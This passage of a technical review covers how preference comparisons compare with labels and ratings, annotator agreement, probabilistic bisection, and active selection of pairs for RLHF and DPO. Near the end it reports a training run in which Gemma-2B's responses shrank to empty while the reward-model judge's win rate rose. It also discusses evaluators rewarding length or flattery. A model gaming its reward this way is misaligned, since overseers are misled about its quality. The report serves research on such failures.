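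Cao and Bayati report that the two-stage method's error was 16 to 45 percent of the error from labels alone, depending on the target precision, and infer that labels alone would need roughly 5 to 40 times as much data to match it. These ratios come from simulations built on the estimates. No worker took part in an adaptive search, which Cao and Bayati say would have been complicated and expensive to run. The simulated evaluators follow the fitted curve and make independent errors, so the ratios are theoretical predictions for such evaluators rather than a measured advantage of human comparisons.

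### Comparing against scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran a more direct test in seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both groups. Two of the tasks, on advertising taglines and search results, had no true answer, so for those they counted disagreements between workers.

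| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
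| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing items produced fewer errors than scoring them in all seven. The results suggest that people do not compare two items by silently scoring each and checking which score is higher, since asking for the scores would then lose nothing. The time savings are less clear, because workers who compared items in pairs may have had fewer answers to give.

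A comparison can be more accurate than a score and still be less useful, because it contains only one bit. Shah and colleagues estimated the underlying quantities from five workers' comparisons and, separately, from five workers' scores. For distances between cities, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, it was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. In their theory, both errors shrink at the same rate as data accumulate on a fixed set of questions, so the better method depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. They recommend trying both on a few questions with known answers before choosing.

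In these tasks a score is also a label, but for a language model it only grades a response that already exists. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes the well-known problem that even trained people use a scale differently from one another, and that the same person may use it differently on another day. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), on expert judgments of aesthetics, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 percent. Their rankings agreed better when they compared pairs.

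Ratings have advantages of their own. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) points out that an option can win a comparison by a wide margin and still be poor, if the alternative is very poor. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) and *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) both recommend combining the two methods. Ratings are often cheaper to collect and quickly separate good items from bad ones. Comparisons can then be used to rank only the best few, since there is little use in ordering the worst.

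Asking people to rate responses rather than compare them can also change what they value. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports that ratings and comparisons of the same language-model responses disagreed in about 60 percent of cases, including those where only one method gave a tie. Among 500 human comparisons, the two methods favored opposite responses in 14.2 percent. But both methods picked a winner in only 41.5 percent, so they conflicted in about a third of those cases, whereas coin tosses would have conflicted in half. The conflicts were concentrated among responses of similar quality, as the random utility model would predict. The annotators' explanations suggest that they also applied different criteria under the two methods. In one case, those who compared the responses liked one for its density and found the other dull, while those who rated them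 separately penalized the first for being dense.

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. When human judges compared the selected responses with a reference model's, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. Evaluating with comparisons may therefore exaggerate the benefit of training on them.

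### Agreement about language-model responses

Judgments of chat responses usually have no answer key to be checked against, so researchers measure how often annotators agree. In Bansal and colleagues' data, a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others 62.7 percent of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, reports agreement near 80 percent on 300 pairs of responses. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.428.

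The paper treats 71.4 percent as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. Whether that is correct depends on why the experts disagreed. Suppose that every pair has a better report and each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.714 when p is about 0.83. A perfect model would match a single expert 83 percent of the time and the majority of three about 92 percent. Now suppose instead that 43 percent of the pairs are obvious to everyone and the experts choose at random on the rest. Agreement is again 71.4 percent, but no model can match the experts more often than that. The share of unanimous verdicts doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because with three yes-or-no votes the pairwise agreement rate determines it.

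Asking the same person twice helps separate random error from lasting differences in taste. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied chatbot responses that did or did not draw on stored information about the user. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 68.0 percent of 75 cases. They were more consistent when they had first called a response "much" better (73.9 percent) than when they had called it "slightly" better (58.6 percent). This fits the random utility model, in which people choose more consistently when the gap between options is larger. It also suggests that much of the disagreement between people could be ordinary inconsistency. However, the sample is tiny, and a change to "about the same" seems to count as disagreement.

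Agreement also depends on the subject. The experts who judged research reports agreed more on law (a kappa of 0.503) and science (0.476) than on daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). Agreement rises further when a task has a fixed protocol and a decidable answer. Three annotators reached 0.71 on such a task in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026).

### When a preference does not point to one truth

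Cao and Bayati's search requires more than reasonably accurate comparisons. It relies on the assumption that the candidate with the higher utility always lies in the direction of a single true value. Such a value exists for the price of a car or a count of points, but for a chat response the assumption can fail in several ways.

People may want different things. Suppose three in five managers believe the car is worth $43,000, the rest believe it is worth $50,000, and all of them compare without error. At any midpoint between these figures, a majority votes for the lower candidate, so the search settles on $43,000. With accurate evaluators, the method finds their median opinion, and asking more evaluators doesn't bring the result closer to what the minority wants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants judged responses to their own past questions. Under ordinary instructions, they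 preferred the response that used their stored information in 38.7 percent of cases and the one without it in 41.9 percent, and called the rest ties. This split doesn't establish that either style is correct.

One way to handle apparent disagreement in human comparisons is to give the model more information about the situation, so that it can predict the differences. In one study, a small model trained on features of the question, the user's memories and the two responses predicted the preferences of participants it had not seen with 72.8 percent accuracy, compared with 59.6 percent for a language model acting as judge. The small model was tested only on 291 pairs about which users had expressed a strong preference. A narrower approach is to claim less, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they said that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of a particular group.

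Evaluators may also share a preference for something other than quality, such as length or flattery. Suppose a short reply is better than a long one by a gap of 0.5, but evaluators add a bonus of 1 to the long reply because it looks thorough. With γ = 1, they choose the long reply 62 percent of the time. Their accuracy is therefore 38 percent, although accuracy below 50 percent is impossible under the random utility model, and collecting more comparisons strengthens the error. Unlike Cao and Bayati's personal constant, the bonus doesn't cancel, because it applies to only one of the two responses.

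Whether people favour longer answers depends on the data. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models used as judges can favour longer answers, but in their own comparisons, from people and from GPT-3.5, preferred and rejected responses had about the same average length. Flattery is harder to check because it can't be counted the way words can. Agreement figures wouldn't expose it either, because evaluators who all enjoy flattery will agree with one another. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers a slight hint that people don't reward every kind of personal attention. When the researchers told the chatbot to use personal information aggressively, preference for those responses fell to 34.6 percent, against 49.3 percent for responses without it.

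Developers can compare responses of equal length, or estimate the effect of length and subtract it. But longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, and subtracting the effect of length also removes some of this advantage.

Shared bias is a particular danger when language models replace people as evaluators. Models may agree because they were trained similarly, so high agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy. *TaP* reports that model judges agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time, well above the human figure, and concludes that their labels reliably reflect human preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic judges chose the personalized response substantially more often than users did, and predicted the users' choices little better than a fixed guess would. In Cao and Bayati's Kickstarter experiment, which compared choices with real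 outcomes, language models chose correctly between 52 and 70 percent of the time. A small test of that kind can expose a shared bias when outcomes are known, but for questions of tone or taste, developers can only compare one group's judgments with another's.

### How many dimensions preferences have

Cao and Bayati's method needs more comparisons as s grows, so it would be impractical for language models if people had thousands of unrelated kinds of reasons for preferring one response to another.

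Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, argue that a small number of preferences explains most of people's choices between answers. They started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, and kept 18,319 in which the user had asked a single question in English and picked a winner. For each, they asked GPT-4o to list reasons that could explain the choice. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. They dropped categories that appeared in less than 1 percent of the data, and the remaining 21 cover more than 89 percent of the original preferences. Clarity appeared in 48 percent of the choices, thoroughness in 39 percent, accuracy in 29 percent and conciseness in 15 percent.

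As a check, they showed 50 people some of the original pairs and asked them to explain the choices from a list of options. More than 70 percent of the answers included the reason GPT-4o had generated, and 8.35 percent included "other reason(s)". This suggests that the categories make sense to people. It is weaker evidence that they are the real reasons for the choices, because the 50 people were explaining strangers' decisions and the list always contained GPT-4o's explanation.

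The 21 categories also differ from Cao and Bayati's s dimensions. Vodrahalli and colleagues counted how many verbal descriptions fall under a few headings. They did not show that 21 numbers computed from each response are enough to predict which response people will choose, or that a language model's φ contains such numbers. Clarity and conciseness may overlap, which would make s smaller than 21. But the meaning and importance of a category also change with the topic. In computer science, a preference for concise answers is partly a preference for short code, and humour matters somewhat in the arts but hardly at all in programming. If each topic needs its own weights, s could be several times 21.

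The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is more directly relevant because it predicts choices. In one run it used 12 features, three about memory use and nine about response quality and form, each with one fitted weight. This is the structure that Cao and Bayati assume, with a fixed list of features and a linear head. Its 72.8 percent accuracy on clear preferences shows that about a dozen features can capture a useful part of what people want. The remaining errors may come from inconsistent users or from missing features, which can't be added by comparisons that only adjust the 12 weights.

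## Choosing comparisons and deciding when to stop

Each answer to a comparison provides at most one bit of information, so the number of answers a developer must pay for depends on which questions the evaluators answer. Cao and Bayati treat the comparison stage as a search in which an analyst chooses each question based on the answers so far, and a stopping rule determines when the estimate is good enough.

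In the simplest case, a single head parameter θ is uncertain, and its true value θ* lies between −1 and 1. The analyst asks a question at a point t by showing the evaluator two candidates, t − Δ/2 and t + Δ/2, where Δ is the same for every question. The better candidate is the one on the same side of t as θ*, so a vote for the upper candidate indicates that θ* is above t, and a vote for the lower one indicates that it is below.

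If evaluators never made mistakes, bisection would be enough. The analyst asks for a comparison at the midpoint of the interval, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats. If the interval initially runs from −B to B, getting within ε of θ* takes log₂(B/ε) answers, rounded up. With B = 1, that is 7 answers for a precision of 0.01 and 10 for 0.001.

But ordinary bisection never returns to a half it has discarded. If evaluators are right 90 percent of the time, the chance of seven correct answers in a row is only 48 percent, and a mistake on the first question permanently excludes θ* from the search.

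### Bisection with unreliable answers

Probabilistic bisection, which dates to work by Horstein in 1963, lowers the weight of the less likely side without discarding it. The analyst starts with a probability distribution for θ and queries its median. If the answer is "higher", the analyst multiplies the density above the median by 2p and the density below it by 2(1 − p), where p is an update weight between 0.5 and 1. If the answer is "lower", the analyst swaps the two factors. Each side of the median held half the probability before the update, so the new probabilities sum to p + (1 − p) = 1. The update is Bayes' rule when answers are correct with probability exactly p.

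Suppose the starting distribution is uniform between −1 and 1 and p is 0.8. The first query is 0, and the evaluator answers "higher". The density, which was 0.5 everywhere, becomes 0.8 above 0 and 0.2 below. The lower half now holds a probability of 0.2, so the median is the point x at which 0.2 + 0.8x = 0.5, or 0.375. This is the second query, and the evaluator answers "lower". The density rises to 1.28 between 0 and 0.375 and to 0.32 below 0, and the median moves to about 0.141. The table adds a third answer, also "lower".

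| Query | Answer | Probability below 0 | Between 0 and 0.375 | Above 0.375 | Next query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | higher | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.375 | lower | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.141 |
| 0.141 | lower | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.08 | −0.023 |

After the third answer, the search is back below 0, in the half that ordinary bisection would have discarded after the first answer. Later answers can outweigh a wrong first answer.

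*Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) recounts an earlier proof that the distribution converges to the true value exponentially fast. This rate requires answers that stay reliable, but human accuracy falls towards chance as the query approaches θ*. Near θ*, an update weight of 0.8 is far too high for an answer that is right 51 percent of the time.

### Repeating the question

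Cao and Bayati deal with this by putting the same question many times and updating the distribution only once, when the overall direction is clear. They count each "higher" as +1 and each "lower" as −1, and keep a running total. After m answers, the direction is clear if the total is at least this far from zero:

√(2m · log((m + 1)/η)).

This boundary grows slightly faster than the chance fluctuations of fair coin flips, and the total crosses it on the wrong side with probability at most η/2. With η = 0.2, the verdict is right at least 90 percent of the time, so the analyst can safely use an update weight of 0.8.

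With that boundary, 8 unanimous answers settle a question. If evaluators are right 80 percent of the time, the average total reaches the boundary after about 28 answers. At 60 percent accuracy this takes about 380 answers, and at 51 percent about 63,000. A precise search therefore uses almost all its answers on queries close to θ*.

The calculation assumes that each answer has an independent error, whose scale is the expertise parameter γ. Independence is hard to achieve by asking one person the same question again, because they may remember their last answer.

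Since a query very close to θ* could use up any budget, Cao and Bayati also cap the number of repeats. If the total hasn't crossed the boundary by the cap, they treat the query as close enough to θ* and return it as the estimate. If the query were more than ε away, evaluators would lean noticeably to one side, and the total would almost certainly have crossed the boundary by then.

### The stopping rule and its guarantee

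The search can end in two ways. Either one question reaches its cap without a clear direction, and the estimate is the current query, or the analyst has completed a preset number K of updates, and the estimate is the final median. K grows only with log(1/(εδ)). Cao and Bayati prove that the resulting estimate θ̂ satisfies

P(|θ̂ − θ*| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 percent of many runs of the whole procedure would finish within 0.01 of θ*. The guarantee does not protect against a bias that the evaluators share.

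It also depends on setting the cap correctly. Let g be the smallest lean that a query more than ε away can produce, where the lean is the probability of a correct answer minus the probability of a wrong one. The cap has to be at least

(8/g²) · log(2K/δ),

and also large enough for the boundary to have fallen to half the average total that a lean of g would give. The analyst must therefore know how accurate the evaluators are before starting, for instance from a pilot. An analyst who overrates them will set the cap too low, and may then mistake a hard question far from θ* for a near-tie.

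The total cost is at most K times the cap. Near θ*, g shrinks in proportion to ε^κ, where κ is the accuracy-decay rate, and detecting a lean of g takes about 1/g² answers. The number of comparisons is therefore of order

ε^(−2κ),

leaving out logarithms. With κ = 1, ten times the precision costs 100 times as many answers. With κ = 0.5 it costs 10 times as many, and with 0.328, the estimate from the Mechanical Turk study, about 4.5 times as many.

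Frazier (2016), in *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation*, analysed the scheme of repeated questions that Cao and Bayati adapt. After n answers the error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, so reaching an error of ε takes slightly more than 1/ε² answers, in line with Cao and Bayati's result for κ = 1.

Far fewer comparisons are needed if accuracy never drops below some fixed level above one half, such as 60 percent, however close the query is to θ*. Then g doesn't shrink with ε, the same cap works at any precision, and the total number of comparisons grows roughly with log(1/(δε)), as it does with perfect evaluators. But under the absolute-error utility, accuracy falls smoothly to 50 percent at θ*, so no such floor exists.

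A good initial estimate from labels or a pre-trained model also reduces the number of questions needed, because the analyst can centre the starting distribution on it. That distribution must still give some weight to values near θ*, because multiplying a density of zero by 1.6 leaves it at zero.

### Several parameters

Searching for each of the s parameters in turn would require people to judge coefficients, which they usually can't do. A clinician with a patient's record can say which of two predicted risks of heart disease is more plausible, but is unlikely to know whether the coefficient on blood pressure should be 0.02 or 0.03. Cao and Bayati therefore have people compare predictions on real cases.

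Let z = φ(x) be the features of one case. Comparing predictions on that case can reveal only the true prediction z·θ*, which combines the coefficients of all the features present. If the analyst varies θ₁ while holding θ₂ at a wrong value, the search settles on a θ₁ that compensates for the error in θ₂. To recover all the coefficients, the analyst needs s cases whose feature vectors z₁, …, z_s span the whole space, and must search for the true prediction on each.

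A Gram-Schmidt step then separates what each case adds. The first direction is α₁ = z₁. From every later vector, the analyst subtracts the parts that lie along the earlier directions:

α_k = z_k − Σ_{j<k} [(z_k·α_j)/(α_j·α_j)] α_j.

If the search on case k returned the prediction ŷ_k, the coefficient along the new direction is

ω̂_k = [ŷ_k − Σ_{j<k} ω̂_j (z_k·α_j)] / (α_k·α_k),

and the estimate of θ is the sum of the ω̂_k α_k.

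The division by α_k·α_k magnifies small errors when two cases are nearly parallel. Suppose the true coefficients are (3, 2) and the cases are z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (1, 0.1). The true predictions are 3 and 3.2, and the searches return 3.05 and 3.15, each off by 0.05. The new direction is α₂ = (0, 0.1), so α₂·α₂ = 0.01 and ω̂₂ = (3.15 − 3.05)/0.01 = 10. The estimate of θ is then (3.05, 1), whose second coefficient is half the true value. If the second case had been (0, 1), an error of 0.05 in its prediction would have put the second coefficient off by only 0.05.

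In general, the distance between the estimate and θ* is at most

√s × (largest prediction error) / σ_min(Z),

where Z is the matrix with the cases as rows and σ_min is its smallest singular value. That value is 1 for the perpendicular pair and about 0.07 for the nearly parallel pair. To guarantee the same final accuracy, the analyst needs predictions about 14 times as precise from the nearly parallel cases, which takes about 200 times as many answers if κ = 1.

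When accuracy decays near the truth, the bound on the number of comparisons grows as s^(1+κ), where s is the number of parameters, even if the cases are well chosen. With κ = 1, increasing s from 20 to 4,000, an ordinary length for a language model's feature vector, multiplies the bound by 40,000.

### Choosing questions for a language model

Bisection requires candidates at chosen distances on either side of the current estimate. A regression model can supply these, and Cao and Bayati's active search outperformed a DPO-style fit on Kickstarter data, where the predictions were numbers. But there is no way to generate a written reply that is better than another by a set amount, so developers of language models instead generate many responses and select the prompts and pairs that seem most useful to label.

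A reward model with a fixed representation and a linear head, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), comes closest to Cao and Bayati's setting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a way of selecting pairs for such a model by Fisher information, a measure of how tightly data pin down the unknown weights w. Let d be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, and P the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first response. One comparison then contributes

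P(1 − P) · ddᵀ,

and the developer chooses the pairs that make the determinant of the sum as large as possible. The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when P is 0.95, so the rule favours pairs whose outcome is hard to predict. The determinant penalizes nearly parallel pairs, just as σ_min does. For equal P, the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a determinant 100 times as large as (1, 0) and (1, 0.1).

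*ActiveDPO* (2025) applies a similar idea when all the model's weights are being trained. It uses the gradients of DPO's implicit reward instead of feature vectors, and selects the pairs whose gradients differ most from those of pairs already labelled.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed an earlier and simpler recipe. They sampled a large batch of prompts and kept those with the highest entropy, estimated from N sampled responses as

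−(1/N) Σₙ log π(yₙ | x).

"Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models" (Muldrew et al., 2024) tests a way of choosing comparisons in two steps. The first step selects prompts with high entropy, where the model spreads its probability over many different replies. The entropy estimate sums over every token, so it also tends to be higher for prompts with long replies. The second step generates pairs of responses to these prompts and keeps the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). GPT-4 then picks the better response in each pair, and the original model is retrained on all the labels collected so far. This cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out. In tests on sentiment and summarization with models of about a billion parameters, the win rate improved by 1 to 6 percent on average.

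Selecting the pairs with the largest gaps is almost the opposite of bisection, because the model already predicts a clear winner in each pair. Muldrew and colleagues hoped to find pairs on which the model was confidently wrong, since DPO gives those the most weight. With a gap of 3, the weight is 0.95 if the evaluator disagrees with the model and 0.05 if they agree, compared with 0.5 for an even pair. The average weight therefore exceeds 0.5 only if the model is wrong about more than half of such pairs, which is a demanding condition, although the size of an update also depends on how different the two responses are. In the first round, the trained model equals its reference, so every gap is zero and the criterion can't rank the pairs.

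### When random selection does as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same combination of entropy and reward gaps on newer models in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on preferred responses, then ran online DPO, in which the current model keeps generating responses for labelling. Judges ranging from a weak reward model to GPT-5 chose between the responses. Random and active selection had equal labelling and training budgets, and the main measure was how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of its SFT starting point.

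Active selection gave no consistent gain over random selection. With GPT-5-mini as judge on harmlessness prompts, random selection reached a win rate of 85.1 percent for Qwen3-1.7B, against 66.4 percent for active selection. The win rates were 85.5 and 78.5 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, and 68.5 and 65.1 percent for Gemma-2B. With Skywork, a stronger open reward model, the two methods were close for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B, and random selection led by about four points for Llama.

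Oh and colleagues suggest that responses sampled from the current model are already informative enough that careful selection adds little. Active selection also lengthened each cycle from 9 seconds to 181. The extra time is a strong objection when a reward model supplies the labels almost for free, but it matters much less when people supply them, because three minutes of computing may add little to the cost of a batch of human judgments.

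The clearest advantage of active selection in their experiments was stability. When they trained Gemma-2B with Beaver, a reward model for safety, random selection lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs. Active selection left accuracy unchanged. Its average win rate was also higher, at 76 percent compared with 55, but the standard deviations were about 20 points, so three runs are too few to establish a difference. The experiments cover only one selection method, so they are better evidence against that method than against active selection in general.

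### Selecting for contrast

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways of choosing pairs and found large differences between them. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models. Small neural networks sharing a frozen representation estimated each response's reward, and the team used the spread of these estimates to measure uncertainty. After a language-model judge labelled each batch of pairs, the team updated the networks and chose the next batch.

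Suppose four responses have estimated rewards of 2 ± 0.2 (A), 1.9 ± 0.2 (B), −3 ± 0.2 (C) and 0 ± 1.5 (D). InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, B and D. Double Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward for each response and takes the best, then repeats the draw to choose the second response, so it usually picks A and B. The team developed two other methods. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the best response from one draw and the worst from another, which usually pairs C with A or B. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible gap within the error bars, here A and C.

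The team trained an 8-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO on each resulting dataset and averaged its gains on four benchmarks, which covered mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat preferences. They also trained separate reward models and tested them on RewardBench 2. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the team treats differences under 0.008 in the average gain and under 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise.

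| Selection method | Average gain after DPO | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For DPO, choosing comparisons with uncertain outcomes was worse than choosing at random, while choosing those with large gaps was much better. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better models than 60,000 random ones. Much of the gain came from the chat benchmark, but without it DRTS still improved scores by an average of 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random selection. For reward models, random selection was much more competitive, and the savings in comparisons were smaller.

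DeltaQwen helps to explain the DPO results because it uses no judgments. It always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and labels the larger model's response as better. It produced the highest DPO score, which suggests that DPO benefits from clear contrasts between good and bad responses, even when the labels are predictable. A bisection search depends on comparisons whose outcomes are hard to predict, so it has to repeat the hard ones. Choosing pairs with large gaps gives reliable labels from a single answer each, but reveals little about how evaluators would make finer distinctions.

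Oh and colleagues also favoured large gaps but found no such benefit, possibly because of the source of the responses. Thirty models of different sizes produce responses of very different quality, whereas repeated samples from one small model vary less. Oh and colleagues also used the implicit reward of the model in training rather than a separate estimate with error bars. Neither team varied these factors in the other's set-up, so it isn't clear which matters.

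### Savings from online learning

The largest claimed reduction in the number of comparisons needed comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices between pairs of its own responses, updating both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts. Their reward model also estimated its own uncertainty, which they used to select the responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, they matched the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Extrapolating, they expect one million choices to match one billion with ordinary RLHF.

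The tenfold figure compares their full method with offline RLHF, in which all responses come from the original SFT model. It therefore includes the benefits of continual updating and a change to the learning rule, as well as any from selecting pairs. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times.

Their evaluator was also a reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It calculated the probability of each choice from the Bradley-Terry formula, and a random draw using those probabilities decided the answer. Its errors were therefore independent and its preferences were fixed, which is unusual for an evaluator. Muldrew, Oh, Melikidze and their colleagues also used models as judges, so none of these four experiments measures how many human judgments active selection would save.

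### When to stop training a language model

These methods have no counterpart to the (ε, δ) guarantee. A language model has no single θ* to approach, and developers usually stop when the labelling budget runs out. Muldrew and colleagues stopped this way, while Oh and colleagues trained for a fixed 625 steps. Asghari and colleagues saved their offline baseline model at intervals and kept the version with the best win rate on separate test prompts.

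When to stop matters because more comparisons can make a model worse. Asghari and colleagues report that models trained with earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. In their own algorithm, each response in a pair gets a learning signal equal to the predicted probability that it wins, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse without requiring a lower learning rate.

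A win rate can also rise while a model's responses get worse. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B trained with the Beaver reward model produced responses averaging 206 characters at the start, 97 after 100 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the judge's win rate had risen from 50 to more than 70 percent. A developer who stopped only when the win rate levelled off could have kept a model that no longer answered. Tracking response lengths would have exposed the failure by step 100, when the average had fallen by more than half.

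## When comparisons are worth more than further labels

With a stopping guarantee, an analyst can estimate in advance how many comparisons a search will need and weigh that number against a similar estimate for labels. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) described when comparisons beat labels as an important open question. Cao and Bayati answer it for sparse linear models, using a quantity they call the label-noise-to-comparison-accuracy ratio, or LNCA ratio.

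### Deriving the condition

Suppose that a prediction depends on s out of d features, that labels have noise with standard deviation σ, and that the analyst wants the whole vector of coefficients to within a distance ε of the truth. An analyst who uses only labels can fit a Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. With n labels, its error is at most a constant times σ√(s·log d / n). Setting this equal to ε, solving for n, and leaving out the constant and the logarithm gives the cost of labels alone:

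σ²s / ε².

The two-stage procedure uses labels only to find out which features matter. This takes about σ²·log d / β² labels, where β is the size of the smallest nonzero coefficient. With σ = 2, d = 100 and β = 0.5, that is about 74 labels, again ignoring constants. This number doesn't depend on ε, so it becomes negligible when the analyst wants a very precise answer.

Evaluators then refine the s coefficients. If each is off by t, the whole vector is off by √s·t, so each coefficient needs a precision of ε/√s. A bisection search with accuracy-decay rate κ needs about 1/t^(2κ) comparisons to reach a precision of t. For all s coefficients, this makes

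s × (√s/ε)^(2κ) = s^(1+κ) / ε^(2κ).

Comparisons are cheaper when this is less than σ²s/ε². Multiplying both sides by ε² and dividing by s^(1+κ) turns the inequality into the LNCA condition:

σ² / s^κ > ε^(2−2κ).

The left side is the LNCA ratio, which rises with the noise in the labels and falls with the number of dimensions to refine. If κ is below 1, the right side shrinks towards zero as ε does, so comparisons are always worth more than further labels at a fine enough precision. If κ is 1, the condition no longer depends on ε and becomes σ² > s. This agrees with the theory of Shah and colleagues, in which the choice between scores and comparisons also depends on the noise.

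With σ = 2, s = 10 and ε = 0.1, labels alone cost about 4,000 queries. The cost of comparisons depends heavily on κ:

| κ | LNCA ratio | ε^(2−2κ) | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.03 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 316 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1,778 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 10,000 |

The two methods break even at a κ of about 0.87.

A developer who inherits a suitable φ from a pre-trained model does not need labels to learn the features. But labels also become more useful, because they only have to fit s weights, which again takes about σ²s/ε² labels. The condition is therefore the same for the first branch of Cao and Bayati's rule, where φ is already fixed and the developer chooses between comparisons and more labels.

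### What the condition assumes

The derivation assumes that a sparse linear model is correct, that the labels have identified every relevant feature, and that a comparison costs the same as a label. It also compares upper bounds on the number of queries each method needs, and either method may need far fewer on a particular problem.

For linear models, the analyst gives comparisons little unfair advantage by choosing them actively while taking the labels at random. Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Regression with Comparisons*, cite earlier work showing that freely choosing which inputs to label improves a linear regression by at most a constant factor.

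Xu and colleagues also give an independent reason to expect large savings. In their work, evaluators compare two inputs, for instance by saying which of two homes is more expensive, whereas in Cao and Bayati's they compare two predictions for the same input. Such answers can put homes in order but can't reveal their prices, so some labels remain necessary. For a linear model with d features, m labels and n comparisons, the mean squared error of their method shrinks as

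1/m + exp(−n/d).

With 50 features, reaching a target error of 0.01 takes roughly 100 labels and 230 comparisons, or about 5,000 labels without comparisons. The exponential term is as favourable as in Cao and Bayati's case of κ near 0.

The easiest assumption to relax is that comparisons and labels cost the same. If one comparison costs as much as r labels, the right side of the LNCA condition is multiplied by r. In the example above, comparisons are the better purchase if each costs less than about 13 times as much as a label when κ = 0.5, or less than 0.4 times as much when κ = 1.

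Measuring human time is better than assuming a value for r. Xu and colleagues timed workers on Mechanical Turk who either estimated the prices of Airbnb listings or compared them. For a fixed amount of time, combining the two kinds of answer gave significantly better predictions than regression on the estimates alone. Comparisons are not always quicker. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people took longer to give a preference than a simple label. The researchers therefore plotted performance against minutes of feedback. After 20 minutes, every method that used preferences was still well ahead of the one that used labels.

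In classification, one label can be as useful as many comparisons. *Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (2022) describes cases in which knowing the outcome of every comparison between an example's possible classes gives no advantage over knowing its true class. With ten classes, one label would replace 45 comparisons. The paper also reports that comparisons could be more useful when the learner actively chose them.

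### The evaluator's noise

The LNCA ratio includes κ but leaves out γ, the scale of the evaluator's random errors. In Cao and Bayati's full bound, the number of comparisons also grows roughly as (γ/λ)², where λ is the constant relating the gap between two candidates to their distance from the truth. An evaluator with twice the random error therefore needs about four times as many comparisons.

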